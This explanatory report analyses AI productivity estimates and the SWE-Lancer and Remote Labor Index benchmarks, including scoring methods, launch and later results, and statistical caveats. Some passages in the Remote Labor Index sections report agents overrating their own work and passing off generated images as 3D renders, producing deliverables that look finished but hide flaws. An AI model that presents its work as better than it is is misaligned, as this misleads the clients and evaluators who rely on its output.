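More code is useful only if people can maintain it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) examined maintenance in open-source repositories that began to accept pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. This study, also observational, matched each repository with similar ones that had not adopted agents and compared how the two groups developed afterwards.

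The effect of agents depended on which AI tools a project had used before. Commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. In projects where developers already used AI code editors such as Cursor, commits rose by only 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change. A measure of how hard code is to follow rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

This might mean that the first AI tool brings most of the gain and later ones add little. But the group with earlier AI editors had only 117 repositories, and they were larger and more popular, so slower review could also explain the difference. Their code had already started becoming more complex two months before the first agent contribution, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

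### From code volume to research output

Kwa's estimate for Anthropic goes a step further, from the volume of code to the research that comes out of it. In his July 2026 note, he infers about 2.8 times the research output from eight times as much code per contributor. His starting formula is

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. He assumes that the amount of other work stays the same, so output grows by a factor of 8^β, and he sets β to one half.

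The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work, such as thinking and writing, but doesn't say how well it does so in practice. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for different degrees of replacement, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. He assumed in each case that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
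| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers put the time they save into that other work. AI must then have made coding very fast for them to write eight times as much code in much less time. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller increase in speed is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output grows by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is near eight.

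The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose after asking people what they found reasonable. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the formula gives 1.9 times the output, and at 70% it gives 4.3 times. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, so the extra lines are worth less on average. When Kwa assumed this, his estimates fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. They would fall further if AI writes more lines to do the same thing, but Kwa doubts that this explains most of the growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, yet AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and his impression is that newer models are not much wordier. He concedes that researchers may also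 write code because it has become fun, which would violate his assumption about how they divide their time.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's 2025 trial, agrees that researchers could plausibly be twice as productive, but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. He suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, which Kwa's formula would convert to about 1.6 times the research output. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about which people Anthropic's average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could change just because different people are contributing code.

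Neither Rush nor Kwa has the data to settle this. Rush's figures are guesses, and so is Kwa's value for β. Anthropic could check some of these guesses by measuring how its researchers divide their time and by comparing how much code people and AI write for the same function.

The speed of AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output, so even a correct estimate of that output would not be enough to determine it. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that the effect of AI on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thinks this is consistent with his estimate. Under one formula he cites, if researchers produced 2.83 times as much and computing power stayed the same, overall progress would be only 1.77 times as fast.

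## SWE-Lancer: paid software jobs graded by tests

In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs that a company had already paid freelancers to do. The payments indicate that someone wanted the code and what it was worth to them, which counts of code don't show. The benchmark tests AI working alone, and one of its scores is the amount the freelancers earned for the jobs that the AI gets right. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes over 1,400 jobs with payouts totaling $1 million, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. *UpBench* (2025), a later benchmark that also uses jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, calls SWE-Lancer one of the first "economically grounded" tests of complete coding work.

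### One company's jobs

The jobs come from Expensify, whose expense-management software has 12 million customers. According to Discover's *Can AI Coding Systems Earn $1 Million as Freelancers*, the company relies on freelancers to maintain it, so it makes its coding tasks public and posts them on Upwork. OpenAI chose 1,488 of these tasks and released a subset for anyone to use, called SWE-Lancer Diamond, which was worth $500,800 at launch.

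The work is quite varied for a single product. The Decoder's examples range from removing redundant server requests to building video playback for the web, iOS, Android and desktop versions of the app. But every job in the public set involves the same repository, so a model that handles Expensify's code well has an advantage on all of them. The score is therefore good evidence about maintaining one large app, but much weaker evidence about freelance programming for other clients, such as building a new website from scratch.

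### From posting to payout

One job paid $1,000 to fix a bug that made users' profile pictures differ from page to page. For a job like this, freelancers write competing proposals that restate the problem, explain its cause and suggest a solution. Someone acting for the company picks one, and the freelancer who wrote it makes the fix and gets paid.

The agent gets the text of the job posting and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to remove the bug. It may also have a "user tool", which starts the app and uses it in a browser as a customer would, so the agent can see the effect of its changes. Each run of the tool takes three to four minutes, according to *SWE-Lancer*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a ready-to-run version of the benchmark.

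The grader then runs an end-to-end test, which carries out a sequence of user actions. For the profile pictures, the test logs in, uploads pictures and checks how they appear across accounts. The agent is credited with the full $1,000 if the test passes and nothing if it fails, even if the fix works on most pages.

Professional engineers wrote these tests for the benchmark, and experienced engineers verified each one three times. SWE-Lancer can therefore include jobs that had no tests, whereas SWE-bench could use only changes that came with suitable ones. End-to-end tests also avoid one of the flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a test could depend on what the programmer called a function.

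About half the tasks involve no coding. In these "manager" tasks, a model reads freelancers' proposals for a job and has to pick the one the company's manager picked. The proposals for one job, inserting images on iOS, differed in which clipboard formats they handled, how often the app would ask the user for permission and how closely they followed normal iOS behaviour.

In the manager tasks, a model earns the job's full price for choosing the correct proposal. This is generous, because the freelancer received that money for writing the fix. The price is therefore a market price for the coding tasks but not for the manager tasks, which make up 58% of the value of the current public set.

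### Pass rate and dollars earned

The pass rate counts every job equally, while the dollar-weighted score counts each job by its price. The two are related by a simple formula:

share of dollars = pass rate × (average price of solved jobs / average price of all jobs)

Suppose a set of tasks has four bug fixes at $250 each and one feature at $4,000. An agent that fixes only the four bugs has a pass rate of 80% but earns 20% of the money, less than an agent that builds only the feature.

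Real results differ less, but enough to change a ranking. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on the 198 coding jobs in the current public set, worth $189,300 in total. Three of the systems in the table are single models in a simple scaffold. In the other two, three models draft proposals, a "manager" model combines them into one plan, and Gemini 3 Flash writes the code.

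| System | Jobs solved | Pass rate | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 42.9% | $80,425 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 48.5% | $70,875 | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96 | 48.5% | $70,625 | 37.3% |
| Proposals first, GPT-5 as manager | 110 | 55.6% | $86,625 | 45.8% |
| Proposals first, SWE-Manager-8B as manager | 110 | 55.6% | $69,875 | 36.9% |

GPT-5 solved 11 more jobs than Claude Haiku 4.5 but earned almost $10,000 less. The jobs GPT-5 solved averaged $736, compared with $1,163 for the ones it failed, so the expensive jobs were harder for it. The jobs Haiku solved had nearly the same average price as the whole set, so its share of jobs solved almost equals its share of the total money.

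The dollar score is also noisier, because a few expensive jobs can determine it. The two proposal-first systems each solved 110 jobs, 91 of them the same, so the $16,750 difference in their earnings comes from the 19 jobs each solved that the other did not. In the full set, the $32,000 feature accounts for 3.2% of the money but less than 0.1% of the pass rate.

The difference can be even larger on manager tasks. When GPT-5 could inspect the code before choosing, it matched the company's choice on 125 of the 265 tasks instead of 117. Its pass rate rose by three percentage points, but its earnings rose from 38% to 54% of the available money. The dollar score better measures how much of a company's spending an agent's successes would cover, but the pass rate is more dependable for comparing two models of similar strength.

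### Results at launch

Of the three models OpenAI first tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It solved 26.2% of the coding jobs and matched the manager's choice on 44.9% of the manager tasks. It earned $208,050 of the $500,800 in the public set. On the full set, it earned over $400,000, while OpenAI's o1 earned $380,000 and GPT-4o earned $304,000, according to TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025).

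These totals make the models look more capable of freelance work than they were. GPT-4o solved only 8.0% of the public coding jobs, so most of its $304,000 probably came from the manager tasks, where it chose the right proposal 37.0% of the time in the public set. Some of those correct choices were luck. Given the number of proposals per task that Tan and colleagues report, a system that chose at random would be right on 23% to 27% of the public manager tasks. If price is unrelated to the number of proposals, it would earn $60,000 to $72,000.

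A model that picks the wrong proposal may still have picked one that works, since several proposals for the same job may be technically sound. Tan and colleagues studied 339 selection decisions on paid open-source issues, using only cases in which the reviewer gave clear reasons. The main reason was lower risk in 43% of cases, a more thorough fix in 29% and easier maintenance in 16%. Speed of delivery broke a tie in 4%.

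On the coding jobs, the models often found the relevant file faster than a person would, but missed how the problem extended to other parts of the app, so they fixed a symptom and left the cause. TechTalks reports that the share of jobs o1 solved nearly tripled when it could make six more attempts at each one. But a client would need a way to tell which of the seven attempts was right, and real clients don't have a finished end-to-end test for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

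The benchmark has no proper human score to compare with these results. OpenAI included only jobs that freelancers had completed, so their 100% completion rate doesn't show how often a typical freelancer would succeed on the first attempt given only the posting.

### The revised set and later scores

OpenAI revised the dataset in July 2025 so that the tasks no longer need an internet connection, which had been a main cause of varying results. The public set now has 198 coding jobs and 265 manager tasks, worth a total of $453,800. Inspect Evals leaves out three more faulty coding jobs. Later scores are therefore not strictly comparable with launch scores.

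OpenAI has also changed how it reports the results. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives only the dollars earned on the public coding jobs, $112,000 for GPT-5 and $86,000 for o3, but not the total available to earn. If that total was the current $189,300, GPT-5 earned 59% of it.

That is well above the $70,625 that Tan and colleagues measured for the same model. The difference is similar for GPT-5 mini, which scored $75,000 in OpenAI's test and $45,625 in theirs. OpenAI ran both models at high reasoning effort, and Tan and colleagues used a very simple scaffold that works through typed commands, so the setup probably explains much of the difference and may matter as much as the choice of model.

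The next scores were percentages. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) reports 79.9% for that model. The most recent score from a developer appears to be the 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026). The table in that announcement also gives GPT-5.2-Codex 76.0%, below its predecessor's 79.9%. The November table doesn't specify the public "Diamond" set, so the two tables may cover different jobs. Neither announcement says whether the percentages are shares of jobs or of dollars.

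The best score on the coding jobs rose from 26.2% to 81.4% within a year, although the jobs, the setup and perhaps the measure changed. OpenAI also built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. The independent results from Tan and colleagues are much lower, at 55.6%, but they come from older or smaller models, so they don't contradict the 81.4%.

OpenAI then seems to have stopped reporting SWE-Lancer. The coding results in its *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (March 2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) don't include it. If 81.4% is a share of the 198 jobs, only about 37 remain unsolved, and some of those may be faulty, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish strong models very well. There are no published scores for the agents of late 2026.

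### What payment adds and what is missing

Payment shows that somebody needed the work done, which may not be true of a task invented for a benchmark. Expensify, for example, paid $1,000 to have its profile pictures fixed. The price also gives some idea of how important each job was, which a count of solved tasks can't do.

This doesn't mean an agent could earn that money. Expensify paid for the whole job, including the proposal, any discussion and the changes made before it accepted the work. The agent only writes the fix, and the benchmark doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent or checking its output. Suppose a client pays $100 to check each fix. If 26.2% of the fixes work, the client spends about $380 on checking for every working fix. If 81.4% work, that falls to about $120.

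**Client contact.** An agent in SWE-Lancer can't ask the client what a vague posting means, so it often has less information than the freelancer had. In 80.5% of the decisions Tan and colleagues studied, discussion helped shape the plan before the freelancer carried it out, for instance by narrowing the fix or ruling out a risky step. The lack of contact makes the benchmark harder than the real job in one respect, but it also means the score doesn't measure how well an agent handles such a conversation.

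A freelancer has to win a job before earning anything, whereas an agent in SWE-Lancer is given every job. If three equally good freelancers compete for each job, each wins a third of the jobs and earns a third of what the benchmark would credit. The manager tasks test whether a model can choose a good proposal from several, but not whether it can write one.

The proposal-first systems bring back part of this stage. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the code, solved 110 jobs in these systems with either manager model, compared with 96 alone. With SWE-Manager-8B, the system solved nine jobs that none of the three models drafting the proposals had solved alone. That suggests planning helps, but the evidence is only moderate. By a rough calculation, a difference as large as that between 110 and 96 would arise by chance about one time in 17, and rerunning a model can also produce a few new successes.

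The agent gets credit once the test passes, even if Expensify's engineers would have sent the code back. Maintenance was the main reason for about one in six choices between proposals, but an end-to-end test doesn't measure it.

The freelancers' solutions are in a public repository, so a model may have learned some of them during training, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Keeping part of SWE-Lancer private offers little protection, because Expensify published those jobs too. Running the tasks offline stops an agent from looking up a fix, but it can still reproduce one it learned in training. OpenAI's audit didn't cover SWE-Lancer, whose jobs all date from before February 2025, so it's unclear how much of the later rise in scores comes from memorized fixes.

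## The Remote Labor Index: how it works and what it first found

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists mostly of creative and technical work, such as logos, floor plans and animated advertisements. People judge the results because a program can't test whether such work is good enough for a client, the way it can test whether a bug fix works.

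The index has 240 freelance projects with a combined price of $143,991. Professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each, but the median was 11.5 hours because a few projects were very large, the longest taking 450 hours. The median price was $200, while the most expensive project cost $22,500, almost 16% of the total.

### Selecting the projects

Upwork sorts freelance work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues removed the categories that an agent couldn't do alone from a written brief, such as tutoring, which requires contact with the client, and project management, which requires a team. They also removed categories of work that evaluators couldn't judge immediately in a web browser. Search engine optimization, for instance, takes time to show results, while desktop software and back-end development (work on the parts of a program that users don't see) are hard to display on a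 web page. About 45 categories remained, and the finished index has projects from 23 of them.

The researchers also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They excluded whole categories and did not remove individual projects on the grounds that a model had solved them. The exclusion makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work in general. Suppose writing made up 10% of all projects. An agent that completed half of the writing projects and 2.5% of the rest would complete about 7% overall.

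The resulting set has a lot of video, design and 3D work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute this to the requirement that evaluators can see or hear the finished product. Models do better on research and writing. These tasks make up most of OpenAI's GDPval, where models score much higher.

Most of the projects came from experienced Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers examples of their past work. According to Brand and Burnham, each had worked at least 2,000 hours on the platform, and they received an average of $41 per sample. This payment was small compared with the original prices, though the work was already done. Brand and Burnham worry that it may have been too small to make the freelancers take care to include every detail that mattered to the client.

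The researchers kept 240 of 550 projects after checking that each had a complete brief, all the input files and a human deliverable that a reasonable client would accept. They replaced company names and logos with invented ones and organized every brief into three parts describing the work, the material provided and the files to hand over. Ten projects are public, in the Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set*, and the other 230 are private so that developers can't train models on them.

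The professionals reported the prices and hours themselves. Most prices are what a client paid, but some are a professional's estimate of a fair price for doing the work again. About 5% of projects have no price and 16% have no completion time. Price and time are strongly correlated (0.785 on a log scale), which is some evidence that they are accurate. But freelancers often set prices by the hours they expect to work, so both figures could be wrong even when they agree.

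### How evaluators grade a project

One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut (a pointed oval). The brief, as it appears in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, calls for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. An agent receives the brief, a reference photo and a table of specifications, and is told to produce only the files described and not to ask questions.

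Scale AI describes a failed attempt at what seems to be the same project. The agent ignored the photo and submitted two AI-generated pictures of new rings, which didn't match each other.

Three evaluators independently compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, using a website that can display 3D models, architectural drawings, video and many other formats. They choose one of three grades:

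| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Worse than the human deliverable, so that a reasonable client would not accept it |
| 2 | Satisfies the brief as well as the human deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | The same as 2, and better than the human deliverable overall |

The majority decides, and a 2 or 3 counts as a success. If the professional's version has small flaws or omissions, evaluators are supposed to forgive the same in the AI's version. They took 11.4 minutes on average, with a guideline of at most 20, and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

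Work can fail this standard even if someone would buy it. Some clients would happily pay $5 for a plainer logo instead of $100 for a better one, but the evaluators compare quality, not value for money. As with SWE-Lancer, the index has no score for a second freelancer working from the same brief.

### What 94.4% agreement shows

Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of their verdicts, but they would agree about that often by chance because almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables without looking at them would agree 94.2% of the time, since they would both fail 94.1% of the deliverables and both pass 0.1%.

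The real evaluators were surely more careful than this. The researchers trained them with videos and written guidance, and revised the instructions until agreement was high enough. But we can't tell from 94.4% agreement whether they would agree about work that is nearly good enough, because there was so little of it. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest countering this with more experienced evaluators and more time per project.

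Comparisons between two AI deliverables are better evidence that the evaluators could recognize quality. Evaluators could prefer either version or call it a tie, and they agreed with each other 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite versions in only 5.9% of cases.

The researchers also reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had passed, to catch any passed by mistake. This was feasible because there were so few. Two of the researchers regraded a random sample from 50 projects to look for good work that evaluators had wrongly failed, and found none.

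The check found no errors in 50 cases, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. If evaluators had wrongly failed 5.8% of the best agent's rejected work, its real automation rate would be about 8% instead of 2.5%. There is no sign that this happened, and even 8% would be low. The check confirms that agents failed most projects, but it is too small to show that the 2.5% figure is accurate to within a percentage point or two.

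### Four ways to score an agent

Besides the automation rate, the researchers report dollars earned, which weights each success by the price of the human's work, as in SWE-Lancer. The most expensive project counts for more than the cheapest hundred or so combined, since 100 projects at or below the median price of $200 cost at most $20,000 in total.

Neither measure registers an improvement from a terrible floor plan to a mediocre one. The researchers therefore also calculate an Elo score, a kind of rating best known from chess. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables for the same project and decide which is closer to being acceptable. If both already are, overall quality decides. A statistical model then turns these preferences into ratings, with the human professional fixed at 1,000. If agents A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that evaluators prefer A's version is

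1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is one half, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The last measure, which the researchers call "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects. For each project, it uses the cheapest acceptable version from any agent, or the human price if no agent can do it for less. An invented set of three projects shows the calculation:

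| Project | Human price | Cheapest acceptable AI version | Cost with AI available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logo | $100 | $2 | $2 |
| Market report | $200 | $10 | $10 |
| Product animation | $700 | None | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | | $712 |

The cost falls from $1,000 to $712, so autoflation is 28.8%, although AI can do two of the three projects. The figure is the same whether one agent did both or two agents did one each. Scale AI's leaderboard has a similar measure for single agents, called "cost savings", but it averages the percentages across projects, so the logo counts as much as the animation.

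Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. In the example, the animation still costs $700, even though someone had to run the agents and check their unusable work. This omission matters a lot at the launch scores, because an agent that succeeds on 2.5% of projects needs an average of 40 attempts per success. Across the agents, a deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to generate, and an evaluation took 11.4 minutes. At those rates, 40 attempts would cost about $94 to generate and take 7.6 hours to check. A client who tried AI on every project could easily spend more on checking than the one acceptable deliverable is worth.

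### The launch results

The researchers tested six agents. Two of them, Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, are finished products with their own scaffolds. The other four are models that the researchers put into scaffolds, which let them either type commands or operate a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. These four could also use other AI models to generate images, speech and video.

| Agent | Automation rate | Successes out of 240 | Dollars earned | Elo |
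| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

The success counts can be calculated from the percentages. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, only the 230 private projects count towards the scores, but the launch percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes only if the total is 240 projects.

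Manus's six successful projects earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, which is less than half its automation rate. They were worth about $287 each, while the average project was worth $633. The paper and Scale AI's launch post both give the $1,720 total, but Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* gives $1,810.

The agents' combined earnings were less than 5% of the total value, even if no two agents succeeded on the same project. Autoflation at launch must therefore also have been below 5%.

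These results are too close to rank the agents reliably. The leaderboard doesn't include confidence intervals, but with six successes in 240 projects, the 95% interval for Manus runs from about 1% to 5%. Even the gap between Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only four projects, and chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in eight. The finding that all six agents failed on nearly every project is much more certain.

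The Elo scores at launch give only modest support to Mazeika and colleagues' view that agents are steadily improving, which they base on newer models generally ranking higher. Manus has the highest rating, although it produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. By the formula above, evaluators would prefer its work to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64% of the time. Its scaffold may have mattered more than the age of its model. The ratings are also based on few comparisons, with a median of 25 projects for each pair of agents.

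The setup probably held the agents back. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents had only an hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. An agent that generated its videos with Google's Veo 3 was also limited by that model's weaknesses, such as garbled text.

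Every agent stopped before reaching its limit of $30 per project, so money was not the constraint. More time and better software might have helped, but it's hard to tell how much. By mid-2026, after improvements to both the setup and the models, the top score had reached 15.8%.

### How the agents failed

The researchers sorted the evaluators' written explanations from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem:

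| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
| --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these failures were obvious even to non-experts. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew childlike pictures from basic shapes. Between 40% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete or had unusable files, depending on how much the categories overlap.

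Scale AI writes that failed projects often had several of these problems at once, but the percentages don't support this very well. They add up to 113.7%, and the researchers gave each deliverable at least one label, so at most about 14% of deliverables can have had more than one label. However, evaluators could stop at the first critical flaw, so they may not have recorded every problem.

Other failures were visible only on closer inspection. The Washington Post (2026) shows a floor plan that looks plausible but doesn't match the client's sketch at all. Another project was to build an interactive map of data from the World Happiness Report. The AI versions looked adequate at first, but some countries had no data, text overlapped and the legends used the wrong colours. Such errors could harm a client more than a corrupt file would, because the client may not notice them before using the work.

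One agent-made web game was playable but ignored the instruction to give it a brewing theme. The Washington Post notes that a person made the game for $1,485, whereas Claude Sonnet made a version for less than $30. Sonnet 4.5 earned only $1,280 in total, so evaluators can't have accepted its version of a $1,485 project, and the comparison doesn't show that AI did the job for 2% of the price.

Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, gave the Post two reasons for the failures. Agents have no long-term memory, so they can't learn from feedback over days or weeks, and they struggle with visual tasks such as picturing how an object looks when rotated. The lack of memory can't explain much here, because the agents had an hour and received no client feedback. Poor visual understanding fits the results better. One project asked for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations, which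 had taken the professional 60 hours. GPT-5 and Sonnet made poor models. Manus made no model, and the earbuds in its animations changed appearance from clip to clip.

Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not quoted as a member of the research team, told the Post that agents also work with different tools than people do. A person would build the earbuds in 3D software, but an agent usually tries to make them by writing code. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 succeeded on four projects when it typed commands and on two when it operated a desktop. That is consistent with Neubig's explanation, but the two-project difference could easily be luck, and the two Elo scores are only five points apart.

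An agent that can't inspect a 3D model or play the game it built can't find its mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues consider this a major cause of failure in architecture, game development and web development. It would explain why agents handed over work with obvious errors.

### What the agents could do

The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents created sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice recordings to opening and closing music. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements from a client's recipe photos, with the required slogan and discount code. Sonnet 4.5 successfully made an interactive web graphic, which needed only code. Agents also did well at writing reports and collecting data from websites.

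Scale AI concludes that agents excel at creating things from scratch but fail at complex editing and at briefs with many precise steps. Some of the successes don't fit this pattern, since separating a voice from its accompaniment and joining recordings are both editing. But these jobs had short, clear instructions, and existing audio tools or a few lines of code can do most of the work. The six agents had at most 25 successes in total, some perhaps on the same projects, which is too few to tell which of these features helped the agents succeed.

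## How the Remote Labor Index score rose, and what it leaves out

The best automation rate on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in mid-2026, when the Center for AI Safety published results for three new models. Even the best agent still failed on about five projects out of six. These are some of the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard, with success counts and approximate 95% intervals calculated for 240 projects:

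| Agent | Automation rate | Successes | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus (launch) | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | 2% to 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |

The first part of the rise, from 2.5% to 4.17%, amounts to only four projects and could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the later part. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only about 1% of the time.

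Fable 5's score was at first slightly higher. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6%. The article also notes that newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.25%, below several older systems. Scale AI's leaderboard lists no model later than Fable 5, so the best agents of late 2026 may well score higher than 15.8%.

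### Better models in a better setup

The three new models also had much better working conditions than the agents at launch:

| | Launch | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold | Typed commands or control of a desktop | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with both |
| Time limit per project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little of what the projects needed | Over 30 professional applications |
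| Review before delivery | No separate reviewer | A critic agent that demands revisions |

At launch, the researchers tested their own scaffolds separately and reported whichever result was better. In the new setup, an agent can write code that builds a 3D model, open the model in the program Blender, take a screenshot and fix what looks wrong. This should help with one of the main causes of failure at launch, which was that agents often couldn't inspect what they had made. Agents can also use a powerful graphics processor for slow jobs such as rendering.

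The Center for AI Safety found that agents rated their own work too highly, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out.

Such a loop could raise the score a lot without a better model. For example, an agent's first version might be acceptable on 5% of projects, and each revision might have a 4% chance of turning a failure into a success. If the critic recognizes every failure and asks for up to three revisions, the agent would succeed on 16% of projects. A real critic misses some flaws, so the benefit is probably smaller. The Center for AI Safety writes that the loop improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

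The Center for AI Safety doesn't report running an older model in the new setup or a new model in the old one, so we can't separate the effect of the models from that of the setup, or credit the whole rise to the models. Even the increase from 4.17% to 8.33% combines a new model with a new setup, because Opus 4.6 had also used a different scaffold, Claude Cowork.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer, because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 succeeded on almost twice as many projects, which is good evidence that better models account for part of the rise. Its budget was three times as large, but it also costs more per token, so not all of the extra money bought more work.

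The new setup is probably the better test of what agents can do now, because it is closer to how people use them. But the scores are hard to extrapolate, because giving agents 24 hours instead of one and adding a critic were large, mostly one-off improvements. The next eight months may not bring a similar rise, even if models improve just as fast.

The higher success rate makes agents more practical for a client. At a 15.8% success rate, a client has to check an average of 6.3 projects to find one success, compared with 40 at launch. At 11.4 minutes per check, finding one takes 1.2 hours instead of 7.6.

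But each attempt may now cost far more than the launch average of $2.34. If Fable 5 cost $50 per project, a third of its limit, each success would cost about $316, not counting the cost of checking the work. Professionals charged a median of $200 and an average of $633 per project. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report what the new models' attempts cost or the dollars they earned, so it's unclear whether the models succeeded mainly on low-priced projects.

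### Why people still judge the work

One client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers usually make such pictures, called renders, by building a 3D model and letting software calculate how it would look. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might not notice these flaws until somebody tried to use the model.

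Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge. This was a frontier agent that opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold for acceptance using four older models, so that its overall pass rate matched the 3.3% from human evaluators. They then applied the same threshold to two models that the judge had not seen before:

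| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Wrong passes by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | At least 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | At least 25 |

The minimum in the last column assumes that the judge passed every project that succeeded. Even on that assumption, more than half of the projects it passed had actually failed.

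The threshold was based on only about 32 successes, or 3.3% of the four models' 960 attempts. The judge could also match the number of passes while passing the wrong projects. Most failures by older models were probably easy to spot, while newer models produce more work that looks good but has a hidden flaw. The Center for AI Safety adds that checking a deliverable properly requires skill with professional software, which is what agents are worst at. To catch the bathroom fake, for example, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry.

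The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order), so it could be useful for tracking whether agents are improving. Its scores are harder to correct because the size of the error differs between models. It overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3, and the right factor for the next model is unknown.

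The critic in the new setup is also an AI that inspects deliverables, so it probably misses many of the same flaws. If so, the loop works best on obvious faults, such as a missing file or a video that is too short, and less well on flaws in work that looks finished.

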